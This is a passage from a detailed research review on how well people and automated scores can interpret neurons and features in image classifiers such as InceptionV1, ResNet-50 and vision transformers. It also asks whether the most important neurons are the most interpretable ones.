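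Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the weak references help on their own. They took neurons from the 2023 comparison, kept the weak references, and replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which give almost no information about what the neuron responds to. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, more often than expected from guessing. The condition without references in the original InceptionV1 study couldn't have shown this, because it removed the weak references too.

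ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80% with ordinary references. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores and conclude that the order reverses, because ViT-B/32 scores about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23.

But a point above a baseline of 60% isn't worth the same as a point above 53.6%, because there is less room for improvement. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a participant knows the answer with probability $k$ and otherwise does as well as the baseline $b$. The accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)b$, which gives

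$$k=\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

This comes to 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control experiment is good evidence that raw scores from different networks aren't comparable, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

The size of this baseline is unknown for InceptionV1. It could also differ between neurons, since weak references with a clear common theme make elimination easier. One neuron could then score higher than another because people can easily tell what it doesn't respond to. An earlier study led by Colin used a semantic control, with queries showing similar subjects, to make such shortcuts less useful.

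### Pictures that look clear

A coherent picture can make people more confident that they understand a neuron than their predictions justify. In the 2023 comparison, when the references were photographs, confident answers were correct more often than unconfident ones for almost every network. When the references were synthesized images, this was true for at most two networks.

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how intuitive the synthesized images seemed as explanations of the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings varied greatly and averaged near zero, even though all three neurons came from a list of especially clear examples. Yet people did much better than chance with such images. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and write that "the reasons for this are unclear to us". People may therefore see a clear image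 or choose correctly and still be unable to explain what the neuron does.

A more basic worry about synthesized images is that the network may process them differently from photographs. Borowski and colleagues found that synthesized images usually activate a neuron about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. When the researchers stopped the optimization early to match the activations of photographs, the images had little contrast and showed hardly any recognizable features.

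*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared how InceptionV1 processes synthesized images and photographs. The synthesized images were visualizations of units in the last layer, each of which stands for a class. If the network recognized a synthesized image of a class in the same way as a photograph of it, the two should activate similar neurons in earlier layers. For much of the network, though, the activations from synthesized images resembled those from photographs of the same class no more than the activations from photographs of other classes did, and the resemblance increased only towards the end of the network.

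They also showed that someone could alter a network to make its visualizations show unrelated pictures without changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. This is possible because optimization explores images that the network never receives in normal use. The concern also applies to networks that nobody has tampered with, since the comparison in InceptionV1 used an ordinary network.

Still, the result about different routes concerns units at the very end of the network. A neuron in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it, so a synthesized image has fewer unusual routes by which to reach it. The human tests are also evidence that these images at least partly reflect how the network responds to photographs, because people used them to choose the right photograph 82% of the time.

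Another reply is to make better images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and changes only the phases. This prevents the optimization from filling the image with the unnaturally strong fine patterns that often spoil visualizations.

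Fel and colleagues tested these images with the occlusion task on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and people predicted the effects better with them than with no references. The study also compared them with older visualizations but not with photographs, so we can't tell from it whether MACO images are more useful than photographs. It also didn't include InceptionV1, for which the older method already worked comparatively well.

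### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images altogether in their main study, which leaves no wrong option to eliminate. They used two other tasks:

- *Localizability*: participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is.
- *Semanticity*: participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

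In both tasks, the explanation consists of a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature is active. Earlier participants had only photographs and had to work out for themselves which part of the image mattered.

The study covers six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which researchers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. Colin and colleagues tested features found by sparse autoencoders in each model's last layer instead of neurons, so polysemantic neurons should be less of a problem.

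To score a click, they compare the heatmap's value at that point with its values elsewhere. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[8pt]\dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a point with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores about 1. Random clicks score $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the mean. This equals 0.5 only if exactly half of the pixels are below the mean, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level for every feature. For a feature confined to a small spot, 80% of the pixels might be below the mean, and random clicks would then average 0.35.

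Descriptions get two scores. *Plausibility* measures how well a description matches the most active parts of the nine photographs, according to a separate copy of CLIP. Its chance level is about 0.19, and scores range from 0.13 to 0.35. *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 participants, and localizability is multiplied by 100:

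| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models score below ViT-B, the classifier of matching size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although it came last on localizability and agreement. The same gap between participants' confidence and their ability to predict appeared with synthesized images, and it remains when photographs and heatmaps are included.

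The two tasks rank the models similarly, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of either one. The order also stayed broadly the same when the researchers scored the clicks against heatmaps from a different method, and when they scored the descriptions with models other than CLIP. But the study uses only ImageNet photographs and features that matter to an ImageNet classifier, which may favour the models trained with labels.

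Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because neither a model's accuracy on ImageNet nor its performance at dividing images into labelled regions correlated significantly with any of the three scores. This evidence is weak, because a sample of six models could easily miss a real trade-off, and the researchers acknowledge the limited statistical power. All six correlations were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77.

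Models whose features were more concentrated in the image were more interpretable. Concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. The scoring rule doesn't explain this relationship, because random clicks score lower on concentrated features, and correcting the rule would probably widen the gap between the models. But some of the relationship is nearly built into the task, since a heatmap with one bright spot shows people exactly what to look at.

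The 2023 study found no reliable link between concentrated activation and the scores of individual neurons. Both findings can be true, because the later one compares the averages of whole models rather than individual neurons, and participants in the 2023 study had no heatmaps showing where a neuron was active. The most concentrated neurons in InceptionV1 are therefore not necessarily the ones people understand best.

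Colin and colleagues also chose their features by importance, unlike the earlier human tests. They removed features active on more than 10% of image patches, then took the three remaining features with the highest gradient times activation for the classifier's prediction on each of 559 photographs. The scores therefore describe features that the classifiers depend on. The study had no comparison group of unimportant features, so it can't show whether important features are easier to understand than the rest.

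## Automatic scores and text descriptions as substitutes for human judgement

The 2023 dataset of human answers cost Zimmermann and colleagues about $12,000, yet it covers fewer neurons than mixed4e alone contains. At that price, few researchers could afford human scores for every neuron in a network. Some have therefore written programs that replace the participant in the forced-choice test. Others generate a text description of each neuron and check it against the neuron's activations.

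### A similarity model in the participant's place

A participant in a forced-choice trial mostly has to decide which query looks more like the strong references. A program can do the same if it can measure how alike two images look. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a measure called LPIPS, which runs both images through an image classifier and adds up weighted differences between their feature maps. Their simulated participant scores each query by its similarity to the closest of the nine photographs that activate the neuron most, then picks the query with the higher score.

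They tested whether LPIPS made the same choices as people for neurons in four layers of ResNet50. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC reached 0.71 in the two earlier layers and was lower in the later ones. LPIPS may miss what two photographs of the same kind of object have in common when the details differ, which would matter more in later layers.

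The simulated participant often got every trial right, so its accuracy said little about differences between neurons. Klindt and colleagues therefore proposed a separate *interpretability index*, the average similarity among the neuron's $M=5$ most activating images:

$$\mathrm{II}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

(An average would need $1/M^2$ in front, but a constant factor doesn't change the ranking.) Suppose that two cats or two cars have a similarity of 0.8, and a cat and a car 0.2. If a neuron's top five images are all cats, the average over the ten pairs is 0.8. With three cats and two cars, four pairs match and six don't, so the average drops to 0.44. The index can detect a polysemantic neuron only if its different features all appear among the top five images.

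The comparison with people supports the index only indirectly, because it tested the simulated participant's choices. Klindt and colleagues also restricted most of their later analysis to an early layer, where the agreement was best, and used a ResNet50 trained on a different image collection, CIFAR-10. There, they found directions in activation space with a higher index than single neurons, but the gap was similar in untrained networks. Similar top images therefore don't show that a network has learned a useful feature.

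### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, kept the forced-choice trial but used a better similarity measure and both sets of references. Their measure, DreamSim, comes from several large vision models that its developers adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. For each neuron, the procedure is:

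1. Find the 200 images in ImageNet's training set that activate the neuron most, and the 200 that activate it least.
2. Use the 180 most extreme images on each side as references and the other 20 as queries. This makes 20 trials, each with nine strong references $E^+$, nine weak references $E^-$, a strong query $q^+$ and a weak query $q^-$.
3. Compute $s(q,E)$, the average similarity of a query to a set of references, for all four combinations.
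4. Turn the result into a probability of choosing correctly, and average it over the 20 trials.

The probability is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ is the only quantity that the researchers fitted to human data, using 5% of the neurons with human scores.

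Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.20 to the weak ones, and the weak query has similarities of 0.25 and 0.30 to the same references. The bracket is 0.35. Zimmermann and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.16, but the formula can't be right as printed. DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit $p$ to about 0.65. Yet they report average scores of 0.99 for some groups of neurons. They probably divided by 0.16, which gives a plausible $p$ of 0.90 in this example.

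Rearranging the bracket separates two ways of finding the answer:

$$\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\big]+\big[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

The first part, 0.25 in the example, comes from recognizing the strong query. The second, 0.10, comes from recognizing the weak one, which is the elimination strategy that complicates the human scores. A program can simply leave out the second part, whereas Colin and colleagues needed new participants to separate the two.

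The researchers compared the machine scores with the 2023 human scores and repeated the comparison with two older similarity measures:

| Similarity measure | Correlation between network averages | Correlation between individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

All three do very well on network averages, but LPIPS does much worse on individual neurons. The averages may also be an easy test. They cover 14 experimental conditions because the 2023 study tested two of the networks in several settings. If those settings included the harder queries, on which people did much worse, much of the 0.98 could come from the difficulty of the queries rather than from differences between networks.

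For individual neurons, DreamSim's correlation of 0.80 is close to the highest we could expect. The human scores are noisy because each neuron has about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82. However, the 0.80 is for neurons from all the networks together, and the correlation within a single network could be lower.

They also made predictions before collecting human data. They chose the 42 untested neurons with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The low-scoring groups averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In trials with 236 crowd workers, people did best on the high-scoring neurons, worse on the random neurons from the earlier dataset and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation on the new data was 0.85. Choosing extreme groups inflates a correlation,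 so this isn't really better than 0.80, but the result is good evidence that the score can be used to find very easy and very hard neurons in InceptionV1.

### What the score found in 835 networks

Scoring a whole network on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, and they estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

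The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best neurons scored about the same in most networks, so the averages differed mainly because of the worst neurons. Some networks had a separate group of neurons with scores just above 0.5, which is close to chance.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the 2023 human study, which had only nine networks, better classifiers were no easier to understand.

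Scores also varied with depth. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and then dropped in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85, but it was based on the averages of 30 groups of layers, so it is weak evidence about any single neuron. Wider layers also scored higher, perhaps because features share neurons less often. Zimmermann and colleagues caution that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

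They also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was already above 0.5 before training, when the neurons seemed to depend heavily on colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images and then declined as accuracy improved. They attribute this to the network first learning simple detectors, such as for colours and shapes, and later replacing them with more complex ones. A neuron can therefore be easy to understand but of little use to the network.

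The score also makes sparse autoencoders easy to test. In the 3×3 branch of GoogLeNet's mixed4b, the original neurons averaged 0.912, and the learned features scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer whose original neurons scored 0.854, features from the best autoencoder reached 0.922. InceptionV1's neurons may already score so high that there is little room for improvement, even where a layer contains polysemantic neurons.

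### How to tell whether a description fits

Unlike a machine score, a text description such as "dogs" or "striped animals" identifies what a neuron responds to. Several programs now write these descriptions automatically. Researchers usually check a description by showing people the images that activate the neuron most and asking whether the description fits them.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why this isn't enough. Imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. We could measure what share of the active images fit the description (recall), what share of the images that fit the description are active (precision), or how many images are in both groups as a share of those in either (intersection over union, IoU):

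| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, rating a description only on the neuron's top images measures recall, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". With precision, the narrower descriptions "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores. Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) scores "pet" above the others.

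Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for any metric. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a concept's correct labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both tests. Of 18 metrics, only five passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a metric is good.

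AUC is a poor measure of how well a description matches a neuron, because it barely penalizes descriptions of rare features for being too broad. Suppose a neuron is active on all 50 zebra images in a set of 50,000 and on no others, and a description fits those 50 images and 50 more. Half of the images that fit the description don't activate the neuron, so the IoU is 0.5. But these 50 errors are only 0.1% of the inactive images, so the AUC is still 0.9995.

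Oikarinen and colleagues classify the forced-choice test as roughly a measure of AUC, since it measures how often participants rank a strongly activating image above a weakly activating one. A participant who thinks that a dog neuron responds to all animals will still choose correctly whenever the weak query shows no animal. The machine interpretability score uses the same trials, so it can't detect this mistake either. Both scores may still be useful for ranking neurons, but a high value isn't evidence that people have the right description in mind.

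### Paying people to check descriptions

Correlation passes the sanity checks but needs labels for images at every level of activation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), workers see a description and 15 images, and select the ones that fit. At $0.004 per answer, having three people label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 for one description.

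A small random sample won't do for a rare feature. If 50 of the 50,000 images show lizards, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including none. The researchers therefore use *importance sampling*, a standard statistical technique in which "importance" refers to the images and has nothing to do with how much the network relies on a neuron. They draw image $i$ with a probability

$$q_i\propto\big|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i+\epsilon\big|$$

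where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar c_i$ is a guess from SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, at whether the image fits the description, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Both are on a scale where the average is zero. The estimate then weights each image by $1/(50{,}000\,q_i)$ to correct for the uneven sampling.

For example, suppose that half of the draws come from the 50 lizard images. Each lizard image then has a 1% chance per draw instead of 0.002%, and gets a weight of 0.002. The other images get a weight of about 2. If 45 of 90 sampled images show lizards, the weighted share is $45\times0.002/90=0.1\%$, which matches the true share. In tests on ResNet-50, this method needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

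Mistakes by raters are the other problem. Workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that rate, one person labelling all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 44 lizards and wrongly mark about 6,500 other images. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the answers. If $y$ of $m$ raters say yes, the error rate is $\eta$ and the prior probability that the image fits is $\pi$, then

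$$P(\text{fits})=\frac{(1-\eta)^y\,\eta^{m-y}\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^y\,\eta^{m-y}\,\pi+\eta^y(1-\eta)^{m-y}(1-\pi)}$$

With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability to only 31%. If the prior from SigLIP is 50%, the same two answers raise the probability to 98%.

Using SigLIP for the prior reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. With the same 1% prior for every image, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, so this saving came from the information SigLIP provided about the images, not from a better way of combining human answers. Together, the two savings give a factor of 150. Using two raters and 90 images costs $0.72 per description, or $720 for 1,000 descriptions. The researchers compare this with an estimated $108,000 without their methods.

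The 1,000 descriptions came from five programs, each of which described 100 random neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives the average correlations between labels and activations:

| Program | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior for all images | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
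| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It is the only one of the five methods meant to fit the neuron's whole range of activation. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models to write more detailed descriptions, but these often fit only the strongest activations. INVERT chooses the description with the highest AUC, one of the metrics that fail the sanity checks.

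But the winner, Linear Explanations, had an advantage because the tested version also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. With the same prior for all images, its lead over the runner-up was only 0.02 to 0.03, little more than one standard error. The lead was larger when SigLIP also supplied the prior. I would trust the exact order of the five programs less than the finding that language models didn't help.

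In the later conference version, *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) again found that the language-model programs did no better than simpler ones and that the best correlations were only about 0.2. They used three raters and 180 images, which triples the cost to $2.16 per description.

The low correlation of 0.2 doesn't show that the neurons are hard to understand. The program may have written a poor description of a clear neuron, or the raters may have made mistakes. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises the same objection to scoring sparse autoencoder features through descriptions. The machine interpretability score avoids this problem because it compares images directly, so it is the better substitute for human judgement when testing whether important neurons are easier to understand.

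### Where a substitute can fail

A score that works well on average can still fail for the neurons that matter most. In the earlier hypothetical layer of 832 neurons, 80 are important. Suppose a machine score has a correlation of 0.9 with human scores among the other 752 and no correlation among the 80. If both groups have the same average and spread, the correlation over the whole layer is $752\times0.9/832=0.81$. This is about as good as the published figure, even though the score is no help in comparing important neurons with each other.

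Description ratings show this uneven performance in practice. In the 2026 version of the crowdsourcing study, importance sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% for neurons whose concepts SigLIP could detect almost perfectly. For the 217 neurons whose concepts it could barely detect, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%.

The machine interpretability score could fail in a similar way. In Inception-v3, many of the most important neurons were in early layers and responded to simple patterns such as vertical stripes. A similarity model might rate a striped shirt and a fence as dissimilar because they share little besides the stripes, which a person would quickly notice. The score would then make important neurons look harder to understand than they are. It could also make neurons that matter to one class look easier to understand than they are, if it overrates the similarity of photographs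 of the same kind of object. Either error could create a link between importance and interpretability that human scores wouldn't show, or hide a real one.

Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that people may start to design networks for a high score. Such networks might score well and still be hard for people to understand. A researcher who tries many autoencoders and keeps the one with the best score runs a similar risk on a smaller scale, because some of that autoencoder's advantage may come from errors in the score.

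These risks matter less when the aim is to find candidates for closer study, since a person will look at the neurons anyway. For claims about important neurons, researchers can test the substitute by collecting human scores for a group of important neurons and a group of others, then comparing them with the machine scores in each group. If the average difference between human and machine scores is the same in both groups, the substitute doesn't favour either. If the correlation also remains strong within the important group, researchers can use the score to rank those neurons. The existing human data include too few important neurons for this test, because the 2023 study sampled fewer than 100 neurons per network at random, and the top tenth would be ten at most. Researchers could follow the design of the experiment with the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons, but choose the neurons by importance.

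## Whether important neurons are the interpretable ones

Many researchers study only the neurons with clear pictures. What they can learn about a network this way depends on how clarity relates to importance. In the hypothetical layer of 832 neurons, 80 are important and a person could understand 208, but the overlap between the two groups could be large or small:

| Compared with the rest of the layer, important neurons are | Important neurons that a person could understand | Share of understandable neurons that are important |
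|---|---|---|
| Easier to understand | 40 of 80 | 19% |
| No different | 20 of 80 | 10% |
| Harder to understand | 8 of 80 | 4% |

If important neurons are easier to understand, the 208 clear neurons are a good place to start, though studying all of them would still leave half of the important neurons unexplained. If important neurons are neither easier nor harder to understand, the clear neurons are as good as a random sample for estimating how much a typical neuron matters, but they include only a quarter of the important ones. If important neurons are harder to understand, a researcher could explain every clear neuron and still miss 72 of the 80 most important ones. That would support the sceptical view, described by Olah and colleagues, that the meaningful features matter less than the uninterpretable ones.

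No published study appears to have measured both how important InceptionV1 neurons are and how well people understand those same neurons. The closest evidence comes from other networks, and none of it directly compares importance with human understanding for a representative set of neurons.

### Class selectivity and ablation

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend most on neurons that respond mainly to one class. They measured each neuron's class selectivity:

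$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A neuron with the same average on every class scores 0, and one that is active on a single class scores 1. The hypothetical stripes neuron would score close to 1.

To measure importance, they set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. They did this in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They chose zero because holding neurons at their means, computed separately for each position in a neuron's map, did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network.

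Selectivity was a poor guide to importance in all three networks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network, where ablating many highly selective neurons had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

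Depth explains part of the negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage. Ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones, while selectivity rose with depth, so pooling the layers can mislead, as it did in Amjad and colleagues' digit classifier. Morcos and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation.

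They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which is also high for neurons that carry information about several classes, and got similar results. They concluded that trying to understand a network by studying highly selective neurons, or by synthesizing images that maximize a neuron's activation, "may be misleading".

One reply is that this measure understates the importance of selective neurons. Zhou and colleagues showed with their bed and waterfall neurons that a neuron can be vital to one class and make almost no difference overall. Suppose ablating one neuron raises the loss by 2 on a single class, and ablating another raises it by 0.01 on every class. Averaged over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the first ablation adds 0.002 to the loss and the second adds 0.01, so the second neuron appears five times as important.

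This reply works well for ImageNet but less well for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. There, the first neuron would add 0.2 to the average loss and easily rank as the more important one. Yet the correlation was most negative in the CIFAR-10 network, so something else must be involved. Redundancy is a plausible explanation for the later layers. Each of the last three layers has 512 neurons for ten classes, or about 50 per class, so the network may lose any one of them without much harm.

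A more serious objection is that class selectivity isn't the same as being understandable to people. The curve detectors of mixed3b are among the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1, but curves appear in photographs of almost everything, so these neurons would probably have low selectivity. A polysemantic neuron, on the other hand, could have an average activation of 4 on one breed of cat, 4 on one type of car and 0 on the other 998 ImageNet classes. If the cat breed is treated as its top class, its average over the remaining classes is $4/999$, so its selectivity is 0.998. The index would therefore rank a neuron with two unrelated meanings far above a curve detector.

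Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features and don't know whether their results extend to it. Their experiments are good evidence against assuming that a neuron is important because it responds to a single class. The experiments don't show whether people could easily understand the neurons whose removal harms performance, and in early layers those neurons could well be simple detectors of edges or colours.

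### Neurons and CRAFT directions

The earlier study with a semantic control comes closer, because it measured both human performance and importance. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared neurons in ResNet50 with directions from CRAFT, a method based on nonnegative matrix factorization. They started from the 80 ResNet50 neurons in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 comparison, which are spread over 43 layers, and found a matching direction for each neuron as follows:

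1. Find the 300 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most.
2. Factorize the layer's activations on these images into ten directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Take 2,900 images, consisting of the 2,500 that activate the neuron most and the 400 that activate it least, and rank them by the strength of this direction.

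The participants then did the forced-choice task, with reference images from the two ends of a neuron's or a direction's ranking. Each person did 40 trials, all with neurons or all with directions. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed 15,720 responses, equivalent to 393 participants at 40 responses each.

The semantic control makes it harder to find the answer by elimination. Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet labels of the strong references and searched the 400 least activating images for nine with matching labels. Where they couldn't find exact matches, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. This worked for all but one neuron, which they excluded along with its direction. They concede that the control only partly worked, since participants could still solve some trials by recognizing the subject.

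Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, revised the study and added VGG16. The accuracies below are from the revised version, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Network | Semantic control | Neurons | CRAFT directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

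People did better with directions than with neurons in every comparison. In ResNet50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the control, so semantic shortcuts are unlikely to explain it. People were also more accurate with directions from deeper layers, with a correlation between depth and accuracy of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

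But the method may favour directions in this task. It isn't surprising that a direction's top images look more alike, because they share a similar pattern of activation across many neurons, while a neuron's top images share only a high activation of that neuron. Klindt and colleagues, using their automatic index, found a similar advantage for directions over neurons even in untrained networks. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the directions' images are more coherent, which is what Colin and colleagues say they measure, but it doesn't necessarily show that CRAFT has found the features the network uses.

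### Were the clearer features also more important?

In the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues measured importance by ablation, setting a neuron's activation or a direction's strength to zero and measuring the drop in the logit on the 300 images that most activated that neuron or direction. They reported that ResNet50 relied significantly more on the directions than on the neurons, which made the directions look both clearer and more important.

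The revised version makes the weaker claim that directions are at least as relevant to the network's decisions as neurons. It estimates importance with gradient times input. In ResNet50, the average difference is 0.0002 in favour of directions, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). In VGG16, the difference is 0.002 and is significant (p = 0.001).

Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because removing a direction can remove more activation than removing one neuron. Suppose a direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons and a strength of 10. Setting it to zero removes 6 units of activation from the first neuron and 8 from the second. If the first neuron has a total activation of 7, ablating it removes only 7 units. If every unit adds 0.1 to the logit, the direction has an effect of 1.4 and the neuron 0.7, only because removing the direction removes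 twice as much activation. Gradient times input doesn't correct for this, since it also grows with the amount of activation.

The choice of directions adds to the problem, because each was the most often dominant of ten, while the neurons were meant to be a representative sample. A fairer comparison would match neurons and directions by the amount of activation removed, or choose each neuron the same way as the directions.

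The revised results are still some evidence against the idea that features are easier to understand because they matter more. In ResNet50, replacing neurons with directions raised people's accuracy by 8.9 points with no detectable change in importance. In VGG16, importance rose, but accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. If importance made features clearer, we would expect the larger gain in accuracy to come with the larger gain in importance. However, two networks are too few to establish a trend, and the non-significant difference in ResNet50 doesn't prove that neurons and directions are equally important.

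Colin and colleagues compared the averages of two kinds of feature but didn't correlate importance with accuracy across individual neurons. This looks possible with their existing data. The ResNet50 experiment with the semantic control split 130 participants between two conditions and has roughly 33 answers per neuron, and they also measured the importance of those neurons.

A simple correlation over all 80 could be misleading, though, because the sample has only about two neurons per layer. Nearly all of the comparisons would be between neurons in different layers. Suppose that an early layer and a late layer have 100 neurons each, with no relationship between clarity and importance within either:

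| Layer | Important | Clear, among important neurons | Clear, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Late | 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Both | 60 | 27 of 60 (45%) | 83 of 140 (59%) |

Combining the two layers makes important neurons appear harder to understand, only because more of them are in the early layer. In other networks, the same error could make them appear easier to understand, depending on how clarity changes with depth. In GoogLeNet, the human scores showed no reliable trend with depth, so the error might be small there, but comparing neurons within a layer avoids it.

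### When the neuron is the wrong unit

The answer could also differ between neurons and directions in the same network. Suppose a network spreads a car feature over five neurons that mostly respond to dogs, much as InceptionV1 does. Each neuron may be important, because it helps to recognize both cars and dogs, but hard for a person to interpret. The direction for cars would be important and easy to interpret. Important neurons would then be harder to understand than unimportant ones, while important directions would be easier.

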